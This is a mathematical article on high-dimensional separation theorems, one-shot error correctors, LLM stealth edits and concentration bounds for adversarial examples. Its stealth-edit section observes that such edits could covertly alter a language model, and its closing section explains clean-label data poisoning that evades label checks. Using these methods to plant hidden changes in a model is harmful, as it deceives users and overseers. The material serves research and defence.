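Points from the ball are much easier to separate than Gaussian points because their lengths vary less. When y is on the unit sphere, nearly all the volume of the failing ball is near its surface and close to the equator perpendicular to y, where |x| is about 0.71. A similar calculation for Gaussian points shows that a typical failure also involves an x with only 71% of the usual length. At d = 50, about one Gaussian point in a thousand is that short, compared with three in a hundred million for the ball. Sidorov and Zolotykh's bounds are consistent with this explanation. When they removed a central cavity from the ball, the growth rate of their limit on N improved only once the cavity's radius exceeded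 0.71. With a radius of 0.9, the number of points from which one random point can be separated grows roughly like 2.55^d instead of 2^d.

Gorban and Tyukin's original proof, which put all the points in a thin shell and bounded the cap that a plane cuts off, guaranteed separation for only 2.7 million points at d = 100, where the exact calculation allows 160 trillion. They also showed that a second plane makes it possible to separate x from many more points. With 7 × 10¹⁶ points at d = 100, a plane perpendicular to x at distance 0.71 from the origin leaves, on average, at most about 31 other points on the same side as x. A second plane can separate x from up to d − 1 of these points if they are in general position. The chance that the two planes fail to isolate x is below 5 in a billion.

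Requiring a gap reduces these numbers. With threshold α, a given pair of points in the ball fails with probability at most ½(2α)^(−d). At d = 100, the guaranteed N falls from 160 trillion without a gap to 2.2 billion for α = 0.8 and about 1,300 for α = 0.6. At α = 1/2, the bound no longer shrinks as d grows.

The Fisher test is also stricter than linear separation requires. In simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 random points, Sidorov and Zolotykh found that whole samples needed noticeably fewer dimensions to become linearly separable than to become Fisher separable. A user willing to search for each separating plane can therefore work with smaller d.

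### Which other distributions allow it

The proof for the ball works because the failing region is so small that x rarely lands in it, which can hold even if the distribution is not uniform. Gorban and colleagues allowed the density to exceed the uniform density by a factor of up to C/r^d, as long as r is above 1/(2α). This factor grows exponentially with d, but the volume of the failing ball shrinks faster. With α = 0.8, r = 0.75 and C = 1, the density at d = 100 may be 3 trillion times the uniform density in places. According to Grechuk and colleagues, a random point can still be separated from any 828,000 points in the ball with 99% probability. Separating all the points of a random sample from one another is harder, and the guarantee then covers only about 900 points.

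The points don't have to be independent, as long as each point's density satisfies the same limit given the positions of the others. Gorban and colleagues credit Geoffrey Hinton with the remark that real data streams are far from independent draws from one distribution.

Their most general condition is smeared absolute continuity. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a set with zero volume has zero probability. The smeared version requires, in addition, that sets with exponentially small volume have exponentially small probability. Write 𝔹 for the unit ball. There must be constants A > 0, B between 0 and 1, and C > 0, the same for all d and N, such that every convex set S with volume at most A^d times that of 𝔹 satisfies

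$$P(x_i \in \mathbb{B} \setminus S \mid \text{all the other points}) \ge 1 - C B^d.$$

The proof takes S to be the convex hull of the other points. Even if the number of points in the ball grows exponentially with d, their hull fills an exponentially small share of the ball's volume, provided the growth rate is low enough. The condition then makes the next point unlikely to land inside the hull. This proves linear separability but not Fisher separability, and N can grow no faster than 1.05^d. The theorem covers at most 131 points at d = 100 and about 10⁶⁵ at d = 3,072.

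Log-concave distributions are a more familiar class, but they allow the number of points N to grow only more slowly with d. For isotropic ones, Gorban and colleagues proved Fisher separability for N up to ae^(b√d). Grechuk and colleagues showed that no power of d above 1/2 can replace the square root. Their example has independent coordinates with two-sided exponential densities, where a single coordinate can cause a failure. If x₁ is between √d and 2√d and y₁ is at least 3√d, the first coordinate adds at least 2d to ⟨x, y⟩ − ⟨x, x⟩. The other coordinates contribute only about −d, so Fisher separation of x from y almost always fails. The probability of such large coordinates is of order e^(−4√2·√d), which is much larger than any e^(−bd) when d is large.

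The number of separable points again grows exponentially with dimension for strongly log-concave distributions, whose density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. Formally, −ln of the density must remain convex after subtracting γ|x|²/2, for some γ > 0. The proof applies concentration to the projection of y onto the direction of x, which, with x fixed, is a function of y with Lipschitz constant 1 and mean 0. The projection reaches |x| with probability at most e^(−γ|x|²/2), and |x| is close to √d. With γ = 0.8 and d = 200, Grechuk and colleagues' bound covers 12 million points.

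For independent coordinates between 0 and 1, the 2017 theorem guarantees that the number of separable points grows exponentially with the dimension d, but with a very poor constant. At d = 500, it guarantees only 141 points even for the largest possible variance, that of a fair coin flip. For uniform coordinates, whose variance is a third as large, it guarantees nothing at d = 500, while the later bound of 1.594^(−d) covers more than 10⁴⁹ points.

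### Repeats, flat data and clusters

The conclusion fails most simply when the sample contains an exact repeat. If x = y, the two inner products are equal and no plane can separate the points. A distribution that puts one thousandth of its probability on a single point will produce repeats within a few thousand draws, whatever the dimension d.

Low intrinsic dimension can be just as harmful. Suppose the data are uniform on a 10-dimensional ball inside a space with d = 3,072. The other 3,062 coordinates are zero and add nothing to any inner product, so a pair fails with probability 2^(−11), rather than the 2^(−3073) of a full 3,072-dimensional ball. In a sample of 3 million, a point fails against about 1,500 others on average.

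The closed curve of cosines and sines from the previous section has only one degree of freedom, but any number of distinct points on it are separable at α = 1. This is because all its points have the same length, and two distinct points of equal length always pass the Fisher test at that α. Short pieces of the curve have substantial probability but almost no volume, so smeared absolute continuity, though sufficient for separation, is not necessary. The separation has almost no margin, however. At α = 0.8, each of a million random points on the curve fails the test against more than 200 neighbours.

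Tight clusters cause failures too. In the previous section's model, where the centres have variance 1 per coordinate, let the members scatter around their centre c with a standard deviation of s instead of 0.5. Two members of one cluster are x = c + u and y = c + v, and

$$\langle x, x\rangle - \langle x, y\rangle = |u|^2 - \langle u, v\rangle + \langle c, u - v\rangle.$$

The first term is about s²d and favours separation. The last is random, with a standard deviation of about s√(2d), and the middle one is small by comparison if s is small. The test therefore fails when a standard normal variable falls below about −s√(d/2). At d = 3,072 and s = 0.01, it fails for about 35% of the pairs within a cluster. At s = 0.1 it fails for one pair in 20,000, so in a cluster of a million points, each point still fails against about 50 others. Without clusters, the probability of failure for one pair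 would be below 2^(−1536).

Moving the origin to c removes the last term, and the members of the cluster then separate from one another as easily as ordinary Gaussian points. But the new plane, perpendicular to u, may not exclude points from other clusters, because ⟨u, c′ − c⟩ for another centre c′ is random with the same standard deviation, s√(2d). Gorban and colleagues therefore recommend finding the clusters, building a classifier that assigns each new input to one of them, and applying the Fisher test only within that cluster.

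Grechuk and colleagues also proved a theorem for any N points within distance 1 − ε of the origin, however clustered or flat, when each is moved to a random position within ε of where it was. If each point's test uses its own original position as the origin, exponentially many points pass. The noise has to be large or the dimension very high. For 100,000 points, they calculated a success probability of at least 99.98% at d = 1,000 if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the bound is useless at d = 10,000 and reaches 96% at d = 20,000.

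All three problems appear in the 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people that Gorban and colleagues tested. A face-recognition network had converted each photograph into 128 numbers, which they reduced to 57 principal components. At α = 0.8, 31% of the images failed against at least one other image, but only 0.4% failed against an image of a different person. Most failures were therefore between photographs of the same person, which the network had learned to cluster together. With all vectors scaled to length 1, pairs failed about as often as pairs drawn uniformly from a sphere of 14 to 16 dimensions, rather than 57. At α = 0.99, the four images that still failed against images of other people were two pairs of identical photographs under different names.

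Some of the same researchers later acknowledged the limitation. *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning* (2021) states that even the assumption that small volumes have small probability fails for data with a rich cluster structure, and describes this case as especially important for applications.

### From single points to whole classes

Separating one point from millions is much easier than splitting a sample in two. Suppose K random points, with directions uniform on the sphere, receive one of two labels by coin flip. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) applies a formula of Wendel's to find the probability that a plane through the origin separates the two labels:

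$$2^{-(K-1)} \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} \binom{K-1}{j}.$$

This equals 1/2 at K = 2d and falls quickly as K grows further. At d = 50 it is 1/2 for 100 points and below one in a billion for 200. This is consistent with the result that 3 million points can be separated one at a time in the same dimension, because separating each point from the rest uses only 3 million of the 2^3,000,000 possible ways to label the sample.

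A plane can also separate a small group of points from all the others. *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2018) gives theorems for doing this with k random points, using a plane that takes little more than k vector additions to compute. The sum of k nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length about √k, so each vector's projection onto the sum's direction is about 1/√k. The projections of the other points are around 1/√d, and the largest of 3 million is about five times that. At d = 3,072, a rough calculation suggests that the plane can separate a few dozen points from the rest.

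*Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (Zhang, August 2026) extended the idea to two entire classes. Zhang models a network's feature vectors for each class as a random vector with independent coordinates, whose variances must add up to at most a constant C, however large d becomes. Zhang uses this bound to express low intrinsic dimension, although the two properties are different. The closed curve above has one degree of freedom and a total variance of d/2, while a Gaussian with variance 1/d in every coordinate has a total variance of 1 and fills all d dimensions.

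Now project a class X with mean μ_X onto a random direction w of length 1. The variance of the projection is Σwᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of coordinate i. Each wᵢ² averages 1/d, so the projected variance averages at most C/d. By Chebyshev's inequality, the projected class shrinks to a narrow band around its projected mean as d grows. The second class, Y, does the same. The separation theorem adds one more condition, which Zhang calls non-singularity:

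$$w \cdot (\mu_X - \mu_Y) \ne 0.$$

If the projected mean of X is larger than that of Y, then by the theorem, w·X exceeds w·Y with probability at least 1 − ε when d is large enough.

A random direction almost never makes the product exactly zero, but the gap between the projected means shrinks as d grows. If the class means are a distance D apart, the projected gap is about D/√d and each band is about √(C/d) wide, so their ratio is about D/√C, which does not depend on d. The proof sets the permitted deviation to half the gap and then chooses d large enough for that deviation, as if the gap stayed the same while d increased. For two Gaussian classes with D = 3√C and variance spread evenly over the coordinates, the projections of one point from each class fall in the right order about 86% of the time, averaged over random directions, whether d is 100 or 1 million.

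Zhang acknowledges that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the means and counts this as a violation of the condition. Zhang proposes starting from the direction of μ_X − μ_Y and adding a little noise, which makes the projected gap close to the full distance D. But this direction isn't random, so the average of C/d no longer applies to the variance along it. If the variance and the difference between the means are both spread evenly over all coordinates, the variance along the line between the means is still C/d. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the chance that a point lands on the wrong side of the midpoint by 4C/(dD²), or 0.13% for C = D² and d = 3,072.

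The opposite case also satisfies every stated assumption. Suppose two Gaussian classes differ only in the first coordinate, with means 1 apart and standard deviation 1, and all the other coordinates are constant. Every direction that meets the non-singularity condition then puts a pair of points, one from each class, in the right order 76% of the time, for any d. If the classes are equally common, no classifier can label more than 69% of the points correctly. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition than a non-zero gap: the variance along w must become small compared with the squared gap. The result then follows from Chebyshev's inequality in one line, so it depends almost entirely on this condition.

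Even in the favourable case, the bound covers one point at a time. For N points in each class, the failure probabilities add up to at most 8NC/(dD²), so the bound allows N to grow only in proportion to d. Exponentially large classes require tails that decay faster, as in Gaussian classes with evenly spread variance, where the chance of an error per point is at most e^(−dD²/(8C)).

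## Correcting errors and learning from few examples

In the literature on separation theorems, a system is adaptive if engineers can change its behaviour on chosen inputs after training, without retraining it or damaging what it already does well. *Turing AI Fellowship*, UKRI's public record of a British project that funded much of this work, describes such a system as able to "learn on-the-job". In *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) say that a corrector should be simple, leave existing skills intact, learn without iteration, and fix new mistakes without undoing earlier fixes.

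Retraining can fail to meet all four requirements. According to *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, preserving the old skills requires all the original training data and a lot of computation for each error, and new errors may still appear. A corrector leaves the original system in place, so engineers can remove the corrector if it does harm.

### Building a corrector

Suppose a network that detects pedestrians in video has reported one where there is none. Engineers can build a corrector from this single error and a large collection of correct detections:

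1. Run the network on all these inputs and record a vector of internal signals for each, usually the outputs of one of the last layers.
2. Subtract the mean of the correct vectors, and keep only the principal components with substantial variance.
3. Divide each component by its standard deviation. This step, called whitening, makes the variance 1 in every direction.
4. Let x be the error's vector in the new coordinates, and use a plane perpendicular to x.
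5. Choose a threshold slightly below ⟨x, x⟩. The corrector fires on a new input z if ⟨x, z⟩ reaches the threshold.
6. When the corrector fires, replace the network's output.

In the original coordinates, step 4 gives Fisher's discriminant, w = S⁻¹(x − m), where m is the mean of the correct vectors and S is their covariance matrix. One artificial neuron can do the whole calculation. To correct several errors with one plane, engineers replace x with the average of the errors, add the errors' covariance matrix to S, and set the threshold at the smallest of the errors' projections onto w.

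For a detector with only two answers, the replacement in step 6 is the other answer. With ten possible labels, knowing that a label is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, so engineers must either supply a new label or have the system withhold its answer and pass the input to a person.

### How often a corrector fires by mistake

A false alarm occurs when the corrector fires on an output that was right. The separation theorem of the previous section bounds the chance of any false alarm among N recorded points, but users care more about future inputs. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2021), in *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, bound the chance of a false alarm on a new input. Suppose the network's ordinary feature vectors lie in the unit ball, with a density at most C/r^d times the uniform density. If the corrector's plane lies at distance θ from the origin, then

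$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{C}{2}\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-\theta^2}}{r}\right)^d.$$

With θ = 0.7, d = 50 and uniform data (C = r = 1), the bound is about one in 40 million. If the density may be higher in places (r = 0.75), the bound rises to 4%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on an assumption that is very hard to check in 50 dimensions.

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, avoid this assumption by testing the corrector on recorded decisions. They project each feature vector onto a line, which turns it into a single number. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the observed distribution of N independent numbers differs from the true one by more than ε, at any point, with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). If the corrector fires on a share a of N recorded correct decisions,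 it follows that, for any ε > 0,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le a + \varepsilon + 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 correct decisions and no false alarms, the best choice of ε bounds the chance of a false alarm on a new correct decision at about 2%. This is cautious, since a standard binomial bound gives 0.03% with 95% confidence. The binomial bound applies to the correct decisions because the threshold comes only from the recorded errors. A similar formula covers the errors that the corrector should catch. If it catches 92% of 288 recorded errors, its chance of catching a new one is guaranteed to be at least 81%.

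The guarantee holds in any dimension and for any distribution, but the recorded decisions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. They also must not have been used to train the network or choose the line. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of inputs changes after deployment.

### Experiments on known and new errors

In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016), Gorban, Burton and colleagues trained a pedestrian-recognition network on 114,000 images with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. They picked 25 false detections at random and built a separate corrector for each from vectors of 4,096 internal signals. Without whitening, each corrector removed its error but also rejected, on average, about 2,400 (2.1%) of the 114,000 true detections. With whitening and 50 principal components, the correctors rejected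 no true detections.

The researchers then used one neuron to correct 25 errors at once. They never achieved perfect separation with 50 components. With more than 87, the neuron removed all 25 errors and kept all 114,000 true detections. This is better than expected for random points. In d dimensions, a plane through 25 nearly perpendicular whitened vectors lies only about √(d/25) standard deviations from the origin, or 1.9 at d = 87, and about 3% of Gaussian points would fall beyond it. Keeping all 114,000 on the correct side would take roughly 460 components. The false detections probably shared features that set them apart from real pedestrians, which would help a corrector in any dimension.

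On a video filmed in Nottingham, with 2,896 true and 189 false detections, a one-neuron corrector for a single error rejected no true detections. As the researchers made the same neuron correct more errors, it rejected more and more true detections. Gorban and Tyukin point out that these errors were picked at random. Grouping similar errors might have reduced the number of true detections lost.

The tests with 25 errors measure only whether a plane can separate known errors from known correct detections. The covariance matrix came from the same 114,000 images. Two later experiments tested correctors on errors that had not been used to build them, and the results were much weaker.

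In the first, Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues classified photographs of broken Roman pottery into five vessel forms. Their network had little real training data and was right on only about 42% of 887 test photographs. The corrector, which used 14 principal components, accepted 157 of the network's answers, of which 108 (69%) were right. For two of the five forms, it accepted more errors than the theoretical limit allows, with 7 of 12 (58%) against a limit of 39% and 11 of 15 (73%) against 46%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of errors. For the second of these forms, however, a result at least that bad would occur only about 3% of the time even if the true rate were at the limit. The researchers also chose the projection lines with the same photographs that set the thresholds, which they acknowledge breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

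The second experiment, in *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained a network on nine of the classes, and it labelled 84% of the training images and 73% of the test images correctly. They then built a multi-corrector, a set of simple correctors with a dispatcher that sends each input to one of them. In the general design, each corrector handles one cluster of errors, but in the version they tested, each corrector separated one cluster of correctly classified images from all the errors. With ten clusters and 20 principal components, the multi-corrector caught about 70% of the errors on test images and left about 70% of the correct labels alone.

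The table converts these results into approximate counts.

| Test | Errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 25 known errors, over 87 components | 25 | 25 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Pottery, new photographs | 515 | 466 | 372 | 264 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 2,430 | 1,700 | 6,570 | 1,970 |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the alarms were false, so replacing every flagged label would spoil about 1,970 correct labels and fix at most 1,700 wrong ones. Withholding the flagged answers instead would raise accuracy from 73% to about 86%, but the system would answer only 59% of the time.

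### Recognising the next error

A corrector that isolates one error may never fire again, even on a very similar error. The easier it is to isolate a single point, the less we can learn about its neighbours from a plane through it. In the clusters of the previous sections, the centres have variance 1 per coordinate and the members scatter around them with standard deviation 0.5. If x is an error in one of these clusters and d = 3,072, then ⟨x, x⟩ is about 3,840, while the inner product of x with another member of its cluster is about 3,072, give or take a few dozen. A corrector with a threshold just below 3,840 therefore fires on x and practically nothing else.

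A lower threshold can solve the problem only if the whole cluster consists of errors. The product of x with a member of another cluster is around zero, with a standard deviation of about 70, so a threshold of 1,920 catches nearly every member of x's cluster and nothing outside it. If most of the cluster's members are correct outputs, the same threshold raises false alarms on nearly all of those outputs.

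Neuroscientists make a similar distinction for concept cells, neurons that respond to one particular person or object. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin list selectivity (responding to only one concept) and invariance (responding to many different pictures of that concept) among the properties of such a cell. Separation theorems for single points provide selectivity, but invariance requires the different pictures to have similar feature vectors.

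The 2021 multi-corrector study proved a separation theorem for whole clusters. Suppose each cluster fits inside a ball of radius R, and the centres lie in the unit ball. For single points, x fails the Fisher test against y if it lies in a ball of radius at most 1/(2α). For clusters, a large enough ball to avoid has radius

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha} + R\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right),$$

because every member of one cluster must pass against every member of the other. With α = 0.9, R = 0.1 and d = 100, a cluster with a random centre separates from about 92,600 others with 99% probability, even if the density of its centre exceeds the uniform density by a factor of up to 0.9^(−100), or about 38,000. The number of points in each cluster doesn't matter.

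The researchers suggest that clusters could explain why their multi-corrector worked with only 20 components. At α = 0.8, the theorem for single points covers just 121 points in 20 dimensions, far fewer than the tens of thousands of images. But the cluster theorem would cover even ten clusters in 20 dimensions only if each had a radius below about 0.037. A simpler explanation is that tens of thousands of images are enough to estimate a 20-dimensional discriminant by ordinary statistics.

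Adding dimensions makes the known points easier to separate, but it also adds weights to estimate, which can make a corrector worse on new inputs. In the same study, the researchers built another multi-corrector to recognise trucks, the tenth class, which the network had never seen. Its performance stopped improving at about ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 100 components, it overfitted, doing better on the training images than on new ones, though its test results were still similar to those with ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 components, performance collapsed. Each discriminant then had 300 weights but, on average, only about 170 images from its own cluster to estimate them with.

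### Learning a class from a few examples

The 2021 theory of Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues describes when a few examples are enough for each of two tasks. In the first, the system must give a new label to k particular inputs. In the second, those inputs are random examples of a new class, and the system must also label future members of the class correctly. In both, its behaviour on old inputs should hardly change.

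Let the new class lie in a ball of radius v around an unknown centre c, and let x̄ be the average of k examples. In high dimensions the deviations of the examples from c are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the cross terms in the squared length of x̄ − c are small, and

$$|\bar{x} - c|^2 \approx \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|x_i - c|^2 \le \frac{v^2}{k}.$$

The average is therefore within about v/√k of the centre. Now place a plane perpendicular to x̄ at distance θ from the origin, and give the new label to everything beyond it. Let Δ be the length of x̄ minus the largest likely error in x̄, so that the centre lies at least Δ from the origin in the direction of x̄. With one example, Δ is |x̄| − v. If the new class is uniform on its ball and the old data are uniform on the unit ball, then

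$$P(\text{missing a new member}) \le \frac12\left(1 - \frac{(\Delta-\theta)^2}{v^2}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad P(\text{changing an old output}) \le \frac12\left(1-\theta^2\right)^{d/2}.$$

With several examples, there is also a small chance that their deviations are not nearly perpendicular. With a higher θ, the plane changes fewer old outputs but misses more of the new class. For any fixed θ between 0 and Δ, the bounds on both errors shrink exponentially with d, so both can be small in high dimensions. Suppose v = 0.5 and the centre lies 0.7 from the origin. One example then gives Δ ≈ 0.36. With θ = 0.25 and d = 100, the plane misses at most 4% of the new class and changes at most 2% of old outputs. With d = 20, the bounds are 30% and 26%.

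The theorem needs Δ to be positive, so x̄ must be farther from the origin than the maximum distance allowed between x̄ and c. A class centred on the middle of the old data fails this condition. The members of the new class must also spread out in many directions. The theorem expresses this as a limit on the density of the class, much as the separation theorems do. If the class in the example varied in only ten directions, the bound on missed members would be 39%, however large d was.

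A very compact class is an exception because all its members lie within 2v of any example. If |x̄| is more than 2v, a plane at distance |x̄| − 2v captures the entire class in any dimension. Whether the old outputs are safe still depends on how the old data are distributed. Networks that gather each class tightly around its centre therefore make learning from few examples easier, and the researchers propose training networks to do this. They point to prototypical networks, which classify an input by comparing it with the average of a few examples of each class, as a practical method that closely resembles their rule.

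This resolves the difficulty with correctors only for errors that behave like a class, as false detections caused by one kind of lamp post might. The CIFAR-10 errors apparently overlapped with correct outputs, since a corrector trained on thousands of them still missed 30% of new ones. The truck experiment used 5,000 pictures of trucks, so it did not test few-shot learning. It did show that the method is fast. Building the ten-cluster corrector took 1.3 seconds, while training the network had taken about ten hours on the same laptop. In the project record that UKRI published, the researchers write that further work is needed "to bridge the gap between current theoretical understanding and practice".

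### Editing single answers in a language model

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models in *Stealth edits to large language models*. For each wrong answer, they add a detector neuron that responds to the prompt's feature vector, and an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model produce the corrected answer. In one version, the edits sit in an extra block inserted halfway through the model. Each edit has its own row and column in the block's weight matrices, so engineers can delete one edit without changing the others.

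The block subtracts an average feature vector, computed from Wikipedia text, and then scales the result to length 1. The detector fires if this vector's inner product with the edited prompt's vector exceeds 1 − θ. In the experiments θ was 0.005, so the two vectors had to be within 5.7 degrees of each other.

The chance that another prompt triggers the edit depends on the intrinsic dimension of the features. Sutton and colleagues define it, for a distribution D and a threshold δ, as

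$$n(D,\delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\left(\langle x-y,\,y\rangle \ge \delta\right),$$

where x and y are independent draws from D. Like the separability estimate described earlier, this uses the failure rate of the Fisher test, scaled so that at δ = 0 a uniform ball has intrinsic dimension exactly d. Their theorem states that a random prompt triggers a given edit with probability at most

$$2^{-\frac12\left(1+n(D,\,2\theta(\theta-2))\right)}.$$

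The factor of ½ comes from taking a square root. Let p be the probability that a random prompt triggers the edit. Two independent prompts both trigger it with probability p². If they do, their vectors are each within 5.7 degrees of the edited prompt's vector, and so within about 11.5 degrees of each other. Hence p² is at most the probability that two random prompts are that close, which is 2^(−1−n), and the bound on p is the square root of this. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, p is at most 0.07%, and with 40 it is less than one in a million.

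The argument holds for any edited prompt, so one measurement covers every possible edit in that layer, but its precision is limited. Sutton and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. If only one pair were too close, the estimated bound would be about 0.007%, and estimating a smaller bound would require more prompts.

Subtracting the average feature vector can greatly change this dimension. Suppose all feature vectors share a component that accounts for 98.5% of their squared length. Two unrelated prompts then typically have an inner product of 0.985 after scaling, so they are only about ten degrees apart and the bound is useless. Subtracting the average removes the shared component, and the same two prompts can then be nearly perpendicular.

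The researchers tested three models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, on factual prompts from two collections. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one given in the collection. When they made 1,000 edits per collection, one at a time, almost no other prompt in the collection triggered the detectors in the middle and later layers. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension, and edits there were less selective, as the theorem predicts. The extra block held 1,000 or 4,000 edits at once with very few false alarms, except in the early layers of Mamba, where detectors more often responded to prompts meant for other edits. Edits worked best about halfway through the models, where the intrinsic dimension was highest. All three models are small by the standards of 2026, and the results don't show how the intrinsic dimension changes with model size.

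The same selectivity would let someone alter a model without its users noticing.

Sutton and colleagues intend each edit to change the response to one prompt only, so a user who asks the same question in other words may still get the old answer. The theorem doesn't determine whether this happens, because a paraphrase is not a random prompt, and its feature vector may or may not fall within the 5.7 degrees. Other editing methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, aim to change the fact itself, but according to Sutton and colleagues, each of their edits affects the internal representation of every input. That makes it hard to guarantee that many edits together won't degrade the model.

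## Why a small error rate can put failures near most inputs

A corrector works because a plane can separate a single error from everything else. In the same spaces, a region of errors can lie close to almost every input even if its probability is small. If the input distribution is concentrated and the classifier errs on a set E of some fixed probability, say 1%, then almost every input lies within a fairly small distance ε of E, so the adversarial risk μ(E_ε) is close to 1. This holds however the classifier works and however engineers trained it.

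Five papers from 2018 proved versions of this argument under different assumptions about the data. Two of them don't need the second premise, but only because they change what counts as a failure.

### Errors on 1% of a Gaussian

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Then, in any dimension, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65, as calculated in the first section. These shares are exact if the error region is a half-space, such as all x with x₁ > 2.33. Half-spaces expand least among sets of equal probability, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains in an appendix on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

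Any other error region of the same probability is at least as close. The median distance to an error is 1.90 if the classifier errs on the 1% of inputs with the largest |x₁|, and about 1.6 if it errs on the 1% with the largest norm.

These distances become a smaller fraction of an input's typical length as d grows. A distance of 2.33 is 4.2% of that length at d = 3,072 and 0.6% at d = 150,528. A distance of 4.65 is 8.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

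Reducing the error rate moves errors away from most inputs only slowly, unless the rate reaches zero, where the bound no longer applies. If the errors fill a half-space, the median distance from an input to the nearest error is 4.75 at an error rate of one in a million and 6.0 at one in a billion. For small error rates μ(E), the distance grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/μ(E))), so doubling it requires reducing the error rate to about its fourth power.

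### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied data for which both the distribution and the true labels are known exactly. Each input lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, and the task is to say which. They proved that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point of that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most of order

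$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The proof follows the Gaussian case. Among all error regions of a given area, a cap around one pole has the largest average distance from a random point on the sphere. A single coordinate of such a point is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/d, so a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of about 2.33/√d, which is 0.10 at d = 500.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points at d = 500, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving a point in small steps that raised the network's loss, returning the point to its own sphere after each step. This kept the true label the same, so every error they found was genuine. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to an error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in 10 million,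 the average distance could be about 0.23 at most, so the network was not far from the best possible for its accuracy. The measured distances for 60 networks with three different designs were also all close to the theoretical maximum for their accuracy.

One of the designs shows how errors can be rare yet close to most inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. On a random point of the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the out-of-range coefficients cancel out. An attacker can undo this averaging by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1.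 Even at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, the theorem limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.41.

With unlimited training data, the same network reached a perfect solution, so the theorem doesn't make fragility unavoidable on this task. A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust, near-perfect classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. It links points whose distance from each other is below a threshold slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere then form one connected group, while points on the outer sphere, typically 1.84 apart, stay isolated. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes the spheres result as covering even an optimal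 classifier, but the bound is infinite when p = 1.

### Any concentrated space

Exact isoperimetric inequalities are known for few spaces, but Mahloujifar and colleagues needed only the concentration function α. Suppose the error rate μ(E) is greater than α(b₁), and let S be the set of inputs more than b₁ away from E. If S had probability at least one half, the inputs within b₁ of S would have probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − μ(E), so some of them would be errors. That contradicts the definition of S, so more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. All inputs except a share of at most α(b₂) lie within b₂ of that majority, and therefore within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

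For a normal Lévy family with constants k₁ and k₂, the adversarial risk is thus at least 1 − γ once

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu(E))} + \sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2 d}}.$$

(The paper prints both logarithms under one root, but its proof gives this sum.) On the unit sphere with d = 3,072 and a 1% error rate, the formula puts half of all inputs within 0.050 of an error and 99% within 0.101. These distances are about 20% larger than the exact isoperimetric ones, but the argument works in every concentrated space. A classifier can avoid this only by making its error rate exponentially small. On the same sphere, any error rate above about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ puts half of the inputs within 0.5 of an error.

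The argument also covers changes to a small fraction of the coordinates, if the coordinates are independent. By Talagrand's bound from an earlier section, a classifier with a 1% error rate has an error within 169 coordinate changes (5.5% of the coordinates) of 99% of inputs at d = 3,072, and within 1,178 changes (0.8%) at d = 150,528. Each change can be of any size. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so this is a poor model of photographs.

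### Poisoned training data

Mahloujifar and colleagues found a less obvious use for the same bound. A training set of N examples is itself a point in a product space, with one "coordinate" per example, and the Hamming distance between two training sets is the number of examples that differ. Fix a deterministic learning algorithm and one test input x. Some training sets produce a classifier that gets x wrong. If a random training set does so with probability δ, an attacker who replaces at most

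$$\sqrt{N \ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}}$$

examples can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ. All the replacements carry correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

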